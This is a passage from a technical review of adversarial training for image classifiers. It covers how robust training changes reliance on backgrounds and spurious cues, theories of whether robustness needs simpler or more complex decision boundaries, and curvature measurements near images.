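| RIVAL10 | Less sensitive to the object, relative to the background | Less sensitive to the object |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Less sensitive to core regions | No such decrease |

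The effect of ℓ2 training is consistent, and the gaps on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds grew almost steadily with the budget. The ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the background changed from same-class to random, while the standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7%. Five or six networks out of ten is about what one would expect if ℓ∞ training had no general effect.

Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the ℓ∞ results on RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M differ because the background cues differ in scale. RIVAL10's ten classes have very different backgrounds, which give a network large, reliable cues. Many of the thousand classes in Salient ImageNet-1M have similar backgrounds, so a smaller change is enough to make a background resemble that of the wrong class. The researchers did not measure these scales, so this remains a conjecture.

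The same tests on Wide ResNet-50s, which have more channels in each layer, gave similar but less uniform results. The version trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 had a background gap 50% larger than the standard version's. But some ℓ∞ versions relied on backgrounds less than the standard version did, which the linear theory cannot explain. Tests on five other convolutional designs, each trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, supported the main findings.

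### Lower accuracy as another explanation

The robust networks might struggle with new backgrounds simply because their clean accuracy is lower. The ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 has a clean accuracy of 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for the standard one.

To check this, Moayeri and colleagues used two more test sets. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with noise, blur and similar damage, which affects objects and backgrounds alike. ObjectNet contains photographs that people took of household objects in their homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The researchers divided each network's accuracy on each new set by its accuracy on ImageNet, which accounts for the lower ImageNet accuracy of robust networks. This ratio was about the same for standard and robust networks on ImageNet-C but lower for robust networks on ObjectNet, so robust networks lost a larger share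 of their accuracy only on the set that breaks the usual link between object and setting.

This control is useful but incomplete. ObjectNet also changes the camera angle, so background reliance may not explain the whole loss. Less accurate networks may also rely more on backgrounds, however they were trained. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) notes that the original ImageNet-9 study found less background reliance in more accurate models. A better comparison would include a standard network with about 56% clean accuracy.

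The difference between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks is harder to attribute to accuracy. The ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 54.53%, close to that of the network with an ℓ2 budget of 5, and the other four pairs of budgets also have similar clean accuracies. Yet the ℓ2 networks had larger background gaps than the standard networks much more often than the ℓ∞ networks did, as the linear theory predicts.

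### A spurious cue that protects a network

Moayeri and colleagues also asked whether a spurious cue could make a network harder to attack. They added a colour cue to CIFAR-10 by raising either the red or the green values of each image by 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale (about 64 of 255 levels). In the strongest version, 95% of the images from the first five classes had extra red and 95% of those from the other five had extra green. They trained ResNet-18s on these images in the standard way and attacked test images that contained the same cue.

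The networks were more accurate under attack when the colour cue was more reliable, and this gain was up to four times the gain in clean accuracy. The colour is too strong for a small attack to remove, as with the red and green digits of Colored-MNIST. Changing the brightness instead of the colour had a similar effect.

Moayeri and colleagues fine-tuned networks on ImageNet-9 images whose backgrounds either matched the class or were random, then tested each network on the kind of images it had been fine-tuned on. Compared with random backgrounds, matching ones also raised accuracy under attack more than clean accuracy in nearly all cases.

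Some earlier work attributed adversarial vulnerability to spurious features. Faint spurious cues can make a network vulnerable, but large ones can protect it as long as the test images come from the same source as the training images. A model can therefore rely heavily on backgrounds and still have high robust accuracy on such images.

### When ℓ∞ perturbations lower reliance

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, study a model in which the standard classifier already uses the spurious feature, so reliance on that feature can fall as well as rise. The label is +1 or −1, and the core feature varies around μ₁ times the label. The spurious feature varies around μ₂ times the label in a share ζ of the training examples and around −μ₂ times the label in the rest. Since both features are noisy, a classifier makes fewer training errors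 by using both. The test data are balanced, so the spurious feature matches the label in only half of the test examples.

The results depend on how strongly the spurious feature correlates with the label and on how separable each feature is. A feature is more separable when its two clusters of values are further apart relative to their spread.

Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes with every update of the weights. Wang and colleagues therefore study a simpler version, in which they train a linear classifier, perturb the training data once against it and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then compare the two classifiers' accuracy on balanced data.

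When the spurious feature was moderately correlated with the label, ℓ∞ perturbations improved this accuracy over a broad range of separabilities. When the correlation was very strong, they improved it only if the core feature was more separable than the spurious one. Accuracy fell when the spurious feature was both strongly correlated with the label and more separable than the core feature. The ℓ2 perturbations did not consistently improve accuracy.

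A rough calculation shows why. An ℓ∞ attack lowers each feature's average agreement with the label by ε. This agreement starts at μ₁ for the core feature and (2ζ − 1)μ₂ for the spurious one. For a budget of 0.01, which Wang and colleagues use in their theoretical comparison, the proportional losses are:

| Spurious feature matches the label | μ₁ (core) | μ₂ (spurious) | Loss for the core feature | Loss for the spurious feature |
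|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 1 | 3 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 95% of the time | 3 | 1 | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 60% of the time | 1 | 2 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

In the first row, the attack harms the core feature more, which favors shifting the second classifier's weight to the spurious one. In the other two rows, the attack favors the opposite shift. The exact solution also depends on the noise and on how the two features combine.

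Ordinary adversarial training on the same kind of data gave the same pattern. But all the evidence comes from linear classifiers and synthetic Gaussian data. Wang and colleagues' result might explain why ℓ∞ training made some Wide ResNets rely less on backgrounds, but checking this requires measuring how separable the objects and backgrounds are, which they note is difficult in real images.

### Dependence on a few pixels

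Training against ℓ∞ attacks removes weak features, which also concentrates a model's decisions on fewer inputs. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) derives this for one-layer networks and finds it in deeper ones. The paper treats this as an advantage because explanations that involve fewer inputs are easier to understand.

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inequality Phenomenon in l∞-Adversarial Training, and Its Unrealized Threats* that if a few inputs dominate a network's decisions, disturbing those inputs can be enough to cause an error. When they covered the most important parts of images or added noise to them, ℓ∞-trained networks failed easily.

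Chen, Dong and Xie (2023), in *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*, repeated these tests with ResNet-18s. They measured each pixel's importance by its gradient, then used the Gini index to measure how unevenly that importance was spread. The index is 0 if all pixels matter equally and close to 1 if a single pixel has all the importance. Adversarial training raised it from 0.530 to 0.666 on CIFAR-100, and from 0.544 to 0.933 on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs.

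The harm appeared only with the larger photographs of ImageNet-100. There, the robust network had an error rate of around 70% when noise was added to the most important pixels, and it did worse than the standard network even when the noise was added to random pixels. On CIFAR-100, the robust network withstood noise on important pixels and covered regions better than the standard one.

Chen, Dong and Xie reduced the inequality in how much a network relies on different pixels, without losing much robustness. They added a term to adversarial training that favored gradients pointing in a similar direction to a standard network's. On ImageNet-100, this lowered the Gini index to as little as 0.694 and the error rate under noise to around 10%. Robust accuracy fell by about two points at most, from 33.28% to 31.20%. A network can therefore be robust to ℓ∞ attacks without depending on so few pixels.

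The Gini index does not measure whether the important pixels belong to the object. A network that relies only on a bird's wing has a high index but uses a genuine feature. Such concentration is a problem when the strongest cue is the background, because the network has little else to use when the background changes.

### Where robust networks direct their attention

Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, compared the importance of object and background pixels, and their result favours robust networks. They outlined the objects by hand in 1,200 photographs from STL-10, a set with ten classes such as birds, cats and ships. They then used six methods to estimate how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer, and tested three convolutional designs. With five of the six methods, the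 average importance of object pixels relative to that of background pixels was higher after adversarial training.

Santos and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may conflict with an earlier RIVAL10 study by Moayeri and others, which found robust networks more sensitive to backgrounds. They object that the study gave no uncertainty estimates and seemed to test few training settings. The later study covered twenty networks, which partly addresses the objection about training settings.

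Both kinds of result can be correct, because background pixels can matter less on average and still have more influence in total. Suppose an object fills a fifth of a picture and its pixels are on average twice as important as the background's. The object's total is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and the background's is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the background still has twice the influence.

Gradients also measure the effect of small changes. In the linear model, a spurious feature three times as large as the core feature has the same influence with a third of the weight, and so a third of the gradient. Some of the six methods also multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, which partly corrects for this. Replacing the background tests the large change that a new setting would bring, so the ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds results are better evidence of how much a model relies on spurious cues.

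### Newer networks and medical images

Moayeri and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare all the patches with one another. Fatima and colleagues show that vision transformers depend on backgrounds too. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with plausible scenery, and pasted the objects at different sizes onto their original background or a random one.

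With the object in the centre, they found the following accuracies:

| Network | Object's share of the picture | Own background | Random background |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1/16 | 38.62% | 8.71% |
| ResNet-50 | 1/4 | 65.87% | 46.58% |
| Vision transformer (CLIP) | 1/16 | 44.78% | 7.15% |
| Vision transformer (CLIP) | 1/4 | 71.31% | 46.43% |

After CLIP training and further training on ImageNet, the transformer was more accurate than the ResNet-50 on the original backgrounds but lost more accuracy when the background changed. Fatima and colleagues used only standard models, so their results do not show whether adversarial training would increase or reduce this loss.

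Medical networks can also rely on spurious cues. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, hid the clinically relevant parts of chest X-rays and found that every network trained on PadChest, a large X-ray collection, still did better than chance. The networks must have used something outside the region a doctor would examine. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, describe the same tendency in foundation models, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks.

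Neither study compares standard networks with adversarially trained ones. Mouton and colleagues made that comparison on medical images, but their ordinary test images came from the same sources as the training images. A more informative test would use X-rays from a different hospital, where equipment and markings correlate differently with the diagnosis. None of these experiments covers text.

### What decides whether reliance rises or falls

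Backgrounds in photographs vary in size, contrast and reliability together, so artificial cues make it easier to see which property matters. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, added such cues to a small share of the CIFAR-10 training images, pairing each cue with one class. They then added the cue to test images from other classes and counted how often the network predicted the paired class.

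A standard network followed a spurious cue 98.47% of the time when the cue was a faint picture spread over the whole image. After ℓ∞ adversarial training with a budget of only 4/255, it did so 4.56% of the time. When the cue was a small, high-contrast patch, the network's reliance on it at first grew with the ℓ∞ budget, and at 12/255 the network still followed the patch every time. Reliance fell almost to zero only at 16/255, when clean accuracy had dropped to about 70%.

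Gao and colleagues also trained networks against attacks that move pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. These attacks easily distort a small patch, and the trained networks followed the patch only 3.03% of the time, with 84.21% accuracy on clean images. The same training did not work well against the faint picture. Adversarial training removed a cue most easily when the attack could damage it.

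Together with the linear models and the background tests, these results suggest the following conditions:

| Cue and attack | Likely effect on reliance | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The attack can erase or reverse the cue | Falls | Artificial cues in CIFAR-10 |
| The cue is too large to erase, and the attack is ℓ2 | Rises | Linear theory and nearly all the ℓ2 networks tested |
| The cue is too large to erase, and the attack is ℓ1 | Rises | Linear theory only |
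| The attack is ℓ∞, and the cue is strongly tied to the label and larger or easier to separate than the core feature | Rises | Linear models, with some support from RIVAL10 and the patch |
| The attack is ℓ∞, and the cue is only moderately tied to the label or the core feature is easier to separate | May fall | Linear models on synthetic data |

Other ways of suppressing non-robust features may have different effects. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) adds a penalty to training instead of attacking the images. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of class and cue that a network handles worst. It did so on Waterbirds and on a set of celebrity portraits, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious cue is gender.

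Changing the content of the training images can also reduce reliance on spurious cues. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) alters images realistically until a classifier changes its prediction, then trains a new network on them, using the new prediction as the label. On Waterbirds, this improved worst-group accuracy by 12% over standard training, although the rarest group, water birds on land, has only 56 training images. Networks trained on other kinds of perturbation still focused heavily on the background.

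A model may not need new features to rely less on backgrounds. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) retrained only the last layer of a standard ImageNet ResNet-50, using images with swapped backgrounds. This made the network depend less on backgrounds in ImageNet-9, with very little loss of accuracy on the original images. The standard network had already learned features of the objects, but its original last layer gave too much weight to the background.

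## In theory, does robustness need a simpler boundary or a more complex one?

Intuitively, robust models should have simpler decision boundaries, because an attack succeeds by moving an input across the boundary, and a boundary with many folds comes close to more inputs than a straight one. García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, argue that a larger boundary gives an attacker more places to cross. Other theoretical work suggests the opposite, because a classifier may need a winding boundary that stays far from every input.

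### Counting the inputs near the boundary

Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, turn the intuition into an exact formula for two classes:

error under attack = error on clean inputs + ε × P

Here the perimeter P is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary, divided by ε. For small ε, P behaves like the length of the boundary (or its area, in higher dimensions), with each part weighted by the amount of data around it.

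Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a unit square and the labels in a band across its middle are random, so every boundary within that band has the same clean error. With ε = 0.01, an attack can push an input across a straight boundary if it lies within 0.01 of it, as 2% of the inputs do. The classifier gets half of these right without an attack, so the attack adds one percentage point to its error. A zigzag boundary three times as long adds about three points, so adversarial training favours the straight one.

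García Trillos and Murray start with the most accurate boundary possible and ask how it should move as ε grows from zero. At first it approximately follows mean curvature flow, in which points move faster where the surface bends more sharply, so bumps flatten out. Differences in data density also move the boundary. Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, prove a similar result for a modified form of adversarial training that proceeds in many small steps. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) shows that as ε approaches zero, under some conditions on the boundary's smoothness, adversarial training selects the classifier with the smallest weighted perimeter among those that are equally accurate.

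The 2024 proof assumes that data occur everywhere in the region, so any boundary must pass near some of them. If an empty gap separates the classes, a boundary that stays at least ε from all the data has P = 0, however long and crooked it is. The formula then gives a straight boundary no advantage, and a straight one may not fit through the gap.

### Separating balls instead of points

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes this second situation. A standard classifier only has to separate points, but a robust one has to separate balls, each containing every permitted variation of one image. The essay says this takes a much more complicated boundary and usually a larger model. It quotes a 2018 comment by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who guessed that the smallest network that classifies all perturbed images correctly is larger than the smallest one that gets most of them right.

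An example with four points shows that robustness can require a more complex boundary. Two red points are at (0, 0.1) and (2, 0.1), and two blue points are at (1, −0.1) and (3, −0.1). The horizontal axis separates the colours at a distance of 0.1 from every point, and no other straight line separates them with a larger margin. But the closest red and blue points are 1.02 apart, so a boundary that winds between them can stay 0.51 away from each point. If an attack can move a point by up to 0.3, the classifier needs the winding boundary.

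In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) ask how many parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights) a network needs to fit N labelled points in d dimensions together with the balls around them. The answer depends on ρ, the balls' radius divided by half the distance between the closest points with different labels. In the four-point example, the straight line works up to a ρ of about 0.2.

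When ρ is at most 1/(5N√d), fitting the balls takes about as many parameters as fitting the points, roughly √N. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, this covers only ratios below about one in fourteen million. At larger ratios, some datasets require at least ρ² × min(N − 1, d) units in the network's first layer. With ρ = 0.5 and CIFAR-10's dimensions, that is 768 units. Against ℓ∞ attacks, any ratio above one half can require 3,072 units. These minimums hold for the hardest datasets that Kim and colleagues could construct, and photographs may be easier to separate.

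### A sum that an attack defeats and rounding restores

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example in which no linear classifier is robust but a slightly more complex one is. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of the input's n coordinates independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49.

Suppose n = 40,000 and every coordinate has the same weight. A coordinate's average agreement with the label is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. (The paper's text gives 0.01, but this error does not affect the argument.) The sum therefore averages 800 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of about 200. It has the wrong sign only when it falls more than four standard deviations below its average, so the classifier is right about 99.997% of the time.

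An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of one half can move every coordinate by 0.5 towards the wrong label. This shifts the sum by 20,000, which is 25 times its average, so the classifier is almost always wrong. Random noise of the same maximum size does little harm because the changes mostly cancel. It raises the sum's standard deviation from 200 to about 208 and leaves the accuracy at 99.99%.

Choosing other weights doesn't help, because each coordinate adds on average at most 0.02 times its weight to the score, while the attack removes 0.5 times that weight. The attack doesn't affect a classifier that uses a single coordinate, but that classifier is right only 51% of the time.

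Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of −1 and +1 before adding them solves the problem. A value of 1 that the attacker has lowered to 0.5 still rounds to 1, so the attack doesn't change the sum, and robust accuracy returns to 99.997%. The conflict between accuracy and robustness here affects only linear classifiers, whereas in the model of Tsipras and colleagues the data rule out any classifier that is both accurate and robust.

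With three coordinates, the plain sum has a flat boundary, the plane x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0. At the point (1, 1, −1) the sum is 1, and lowering every coordinate by 1/3 brings it to zero, so the point's ℓ∞ margin is 1/3. With rounding, the boundary consists of six quarter-planes that meet at right angles. It has more pieces than the plane but is further from the same point, whose margin rises to 1.

Rounding works only because each coordinate has two possible values. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had already found the same effect in a similar model. Most pixels in MNIST's handwritten digits are almost black or white, so the researchers added a rounding step to an MNIST network, which made it nearly as robust as the best models of the time against ℓ∞ changes of 0.1. Ordinary photographs contain many intermediate values, so rounding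 doesn't carry over to them.

Schmidt and colleagues give another reason why robust classifiers are hard to obtain. In their model with d normally distributed features, one example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one takes on the order of √d examples, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The robust classifier is still linear, so a failure to train a robust model may reflect a shortage of data even if the boundary it needs is simple.

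### A shortcut that hides a hard problem

In Nakkiran's other construction, a robust classifier needs exponentially more computation than a standard one. Each input contains a random n-bit string z, and its label is g(z), where g is a function no fast program can predict much better than by guessing. One more coordinate encodes the label as a small value, ε if the label is 1 and 0 if it is 0.

A standard classifier can ignore z and use only this extra coordinate to classify every input correctly. Its boundary is a flat plane halfway between 0 and ε. But an attacker with a budget of ε can replace one value with the other. A robust classifier has to compute g(z) instead, which is possible because the digits of z can still be rounded back after small changes. If g assigns labels at random, the obvious method is a table with an entry for every string. For n = 100, that is about 10³⁰ entries,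 and the boundary has to separate that many corners of a cube in an arbitrary pattern.

Nakkiran also describes a milder version, where g is too hard only for networks of a certain size. This is closer to a photograph in which a faint texture reveals the class but recognising the animal's shape takes a larger network. Neither version shows that real photographs have this structure. Nakkiran assumes that robust image classifiers exist, because people seem to be robust, and gives complexity, a shortage of data and the difficulty of the search itself as possible reasons why training fails to find them.

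### Islands around wrong labels

So far the robust boundary has been the more complex one. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) describes a common situation in which it should be simpler. Real datasets contain wrong labels, and a standard network can fit all of them. If it does, its boundary encloses a small region of the wrong class around each mislabelled image, inside the region of the correct class.

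Fitting a few mislabelled training examples can provably make a classifier vulnerable on most of the data. Suppose the inputs of each class form clumps of radius r, and every clump contains a mislabelled training example. A classifier that fits all the labels gives the wrong answer at each of those examples. Every other input in a clump is within 2r of its mislabelled example, so an attacker who can move inputs by up to 2r can always cause an error. With 100 equally common clumps and 1% of labels wrong, about 92,000 training examples are enough for every clump to contain a mislabelled one with 99% probability.

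A robust classifier has to leave these labels unfitted, which removes the islands. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. A standard network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit the labels of 997 training images, 994 of them from the randomised set. The robust network must still have fitted most of the random labels, since 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images is 9,000.

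Adversarial training also makes networks misclassify some unusual examples whose labels are correct. Sanyal and colleagues trained networks on points in a plane that formed coloured circles of different sizes. Standard networks classified every circle correctly, but their boundaries ran very close to many of them. Adversarially trained networks had simpler boundaries with wider margins around the large circles, but they misclassified some of the small ones.

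### Stepped boundaries

Small margins can also arise without wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues consider correctly labelled data arranged like a staircase, with one class clustered around the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on, and the other around (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on. A straight line between the two rows classifies everything correctly. So does a chessboard rule, which rounds both coordinates to whole numbers and assigns the class by whether their sum is even.

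| Boundary | ℓ2 margin of the central points | ℓ∞ margin of the central points |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Chessboard | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Sanyal and colleagues trained networks on data of this kind and plotted their boundaries. Standard training gave the simplest boundary and the smallest margins, and adversarial training gave the most complex boundary and the largest margins. A network trained to learn a separate label for every clump, without adversarial training, fell between the two. Finer labels also helped on photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100, with its predictions then merged into broader categories, made fewer errors under attack than one trained directly on the broad categories.

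They judged the complexity of these boundaries by eye, in two dimensions. They point out that a more complex-looking boundary need not come from a more complex family of classifiers. One standard measure of a family's complexity is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. In their proof, the family that includes the chessboard has a VC dimension one lower than the family of straight lines. Kienitz (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, reports measurements supporting the view that robustness needs a more complex boundary.

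### Why training may not find the larger margin

Even if a complex boundary would be more robust, training might not produce it. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to make the best use of that feature. They built datasets in which features of different simplicity all predict the label.

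One of these datasets has 50 coordinates. In the first, positive and negative examples lie on opposite sides of zero, so one cut separates them. In each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. Any one of the 50 coordinates is enough to classify every example correctly. The networks used only the first, and their predictions did not change when Shah and colleagues replaced the other 49 with values from random examples. The networks could learn the banded coordinates, since they reached 100% accuracy when the first coordinate was missing.

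This preference for the simple feature makes the margin small. A classifier that averaged the evidence from all d coordinates would change its answer only if an attacker changed a large share of them. Changing k coordinates by c each takes an ℓ2 perturbation of length c√k, so the margin grows in proportion to √d, or about sevenfold as d goes from 1 to 50. A network that uses only one coordinate has the same margin however many others are available.

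Shah and colleagues found similar behaviour with images. They stacked a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car, and a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck. Four network designs relied only on the digit, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. When the researchers looked for a single perturbation that would fool one of these networks on many images, 99.3% of it fell on the digit. In another artificial dataset, networks used a simple feature that was right 95% of the time and ignored harder ones that were always right.

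Adversarial training did not correct this. It increased the margin somewhat by combining several simple features, but the networks still ignored all the complex ones. In the staircase experiment, by contrast, adversarial training did find a more complex boundary. A robust solution may therefore require complexity that adversarial training produces only in some cases. If the simple feature is an image's background and the complex one is an animal's shape, a network that ignores the complex feature has not learned the genuine one.

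### The law of robustness

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that a smooth function can need far more parameters than a rough one. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in a function's output per unit of distance in its input. If a network's output is 1 at an image and 0 at the decision boundary, the image is at least 1/L from the boundary.

For a network with p parameters that fits n noisy labels in d dimensions more closely than the true pattern alone would allow, their law of robustness is, leaving out a constant and logarithmic factors,

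L ≥ √(nd/p)

A counting argument explains why fitting noisy labels smoothly takes many parameters. When inputs have length 1 and a large number of dimensions d, a function with Lipschitz constant L typically varies by only about L/√d across them. The chance that one fixed function matches the noise in n labels is therefore roughly e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains about e^p noticeably different functions, so for one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about nd/L². Equivalently, L must be at least about √(nd/p).

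With the dimensions of CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. Taking the missing constant to be 1 gives:

| Parameters | Smallest possible L | Margin that this L guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 million | 10 | 0.1 |
| 154 million | 1 | 1 |

These figures are only illustrative, because real photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. But they show that about n parameters are enough to fit the labels, while fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many.

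The law assumes that the data are spread out like points on a high-dimensional sphere. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) drop this assumption and obtain a weaker lower bound on L, √(n/p), without the factor d. They also find that for some data, L must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), however many parameters the model has. With 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is only 1.004, so in that many dimensions this second bound matters only for astronomically large datasets.

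Under the law, a large network is necessary for smoothness but not sufficient, because standard training can still produce a rough function in a network of any size. Smoothness on the training images also doesn't guarantee good results on new ones. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies this gap, which Bubeck and Sellke had left as an open problem. Suppose the labels are numbers whose noise has a variance of 0.04, and a function with L = 1 fits all of them exactly. An attack of size 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.1, so the squared error under attack is at most 0.01 on the training data. On new data, the squared error is at least 0.04 even without an attack, because the noise is unpredictable.

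The law also applies only to networks that fit the noise. A robust network that doesn't fit all the wrong labels, like Sanyal and colleagues' MNIST network, avoids part of the law's requirement.

### Size and shape can move in opposite directions

A smoother boundary can need a larger network. For example, a 23-sided polygon that approximates a circle turns by only about 16 degrees at each corner, compared with 120 degrees for a triangle, but a simple network needs roughly one unit per side to represent it.

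A boundary can also be complex overall but simple near the data. In Nakkiran's example with three coordinates, rounding replaces one plane with six pieces and sharp corners. But if an attacker lowers only the first coordinate of (1, 1, −1), the point reaches a flat piece of the boundary one unit away. An experimenter might therefore call this boundary simple after measuring curvature around data points, but would call it complex after counting its pieces.

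Whether robustness simplifies the boundary also depends on the standard model. If the standard model has fitted wrong labels, its boundary contains islands around those points that a robust model should not have. If it relies on a shortcut, as in Nakkiran's hard problem or Shah and colleagues' banded data, its boundary is simpler than a robust one can be. A network trained on photographs may fit a few wrong labels and also rely on an easy texture for most images. We cannot tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

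### What if the categories themselves are intricate?

All these arguments assume that the correct categories are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist. In the discussion of *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, one reader objected that many real categories may have no neat boundaries. The reader's example was Newton's method for solving the equation z³ = 1, which has three solutions among the complex numbers. From a starting guess z, the method repeatedly computes

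z − (z³ − 1)/(3z²)

and almost every starting point leads to one of the three solutions. One might expect the plane to divide into three neat sectors. Instead, the regions form a fractal, with smaller copies of the same pattern at every scale, and every point on the border between two regions also touches the third. The rule is one line long, but a tiny change in the starting point can change the answer.

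The reader suspected that the success of a business plan depends on its details in a similar way. Another participant replied that a category can be learnable without a smooth boundary, and that the problem is the approximations current methods learn. The reader answered that the boundary's fine structure makes no difference for most points but matters when an adversary chooses the point.

How much a boundary's complexity affects robustness depends on how much data lies near it. If data is spread evenly over a plane, the share of points within ε of an ordinary curve shrinks in proportion to ε. For a fractal boundary of dimension 1.5, it shrinks only in proportion to √ε, so an attacker limited to perturbations a hundredth the size can still reach a tenth as many points. Even a perfect classifier with such a boundary would be vulnerable on many inputs.

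The objection is weaker for photographs at the usual perturbation budgets. Sanyal and colleagues cite evidence that the classes in image datasets are already well separated, so any fractal border between "cow" and "horse" could lie among pictures that nobody would take. But Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that attacks within 8/255 change what people see in about a tenth of CIFAR-10's tiny images. The reader also proposed blending the prompts for a horse, a salad bowl and a mountain in an image generator, classifying the resulting pictures and mapping where the labels change. A jagged map would support the objection, although the jaggedness could come from the generator or the classifier rather than the categories.

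## What do measurements of trained networks' boundaries show?

Researchers can measure only parts of a trained network's decision boundary, usually those near images from the dataset, and their results seem to conflict. Near these images, robust networks are smoother than standard ones. Some studies conclude that robust networks have more complex boundaries, but their evidence is weaker.

### Curvature near an image

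The second derivative of a curve measures how fast its slope changes. The counterpart for a loss that depends on 3,072 colour values is the Hessian H, a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for each value. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. For example, the loss 5x₁² + 0.1x₂² has eigenvalues of 10 and 0.2, so its slope changes fifty times as fast along x₁ as along x₂.

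For a CIFAR-10 image, the table has more than nine million entries. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, avoided computing it in full. They compared the gradient of the loss ℓ at an image x with the gradient a short distance h away in a direction z:

Hz ≈ [∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)] / h

The step h must not be too small, because the score has no curvature within any one of a network's linear pieces. A moderate step captures the change of slope from one piece to the next.

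Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured these curvatures in a standard ResNet-18 before and after training it on adversarial examples for 20 more passes through CIFAR-10. On average over 100 test images, a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large before the extra training, which reduced them sharply. The same happened on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

Lower curvature also narrowed the gap between single-step and multi-step attacks. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under a single-step attack and 0.2% under PGD with 20 steps. After the extra training, accuracy was 61.0% under the single-step attack and 56.9% under PGD. If the loss is nearly linear, the first gradient already points in close to the best direction, so further steps add little.

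*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) compares robust training methods using a similar measure, the largest eigenvalue averaged over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It also associates a flatter loss with greater robustness.

### Why curvature helps an attacker

Suppose an image is misclassified once its loss has risen by c. Let ‖g‖ be the length of the gradient and ν the largest eigenvalue. If the loss is roughly quadratic near the image, a change of ℓ2 length r raises it by at most ‖g‖r + νr²/2. Setting this equal to c and solving for r gives a lower limit on the length of any successful attack:

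r ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, an attacker needs a change of length 1 if the loss has no curvature. The limit falls to 0.5 when the curvature ν is 4 and to 0.33 when ν is 12.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the length of the shortest successful attack, which is close to the lower limit when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine of the angle between these two directions was 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it. For ν = 4, the shortest successful attack has a length between 0.50 and 0.61 when the cosine is 0.43, and between 0.50 and 0.52 when it is 0.90.

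However, the curvature of the loss can change while the decision boundary keeps its shape. For a linear classifier with the common loss log(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score for the correct label, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian with respect to the input is a quarter of the squared length of the weight vector at the boundary. Scaling down the classifier so that this length falls from 10 to 1 lowers the eigenvalue from 25 to 0.25, but the boundary remains the same plane. Adversarial training penalises large weights and gradients, so some of the measured fall in curvature may not reflect a change in the boundary's shape.

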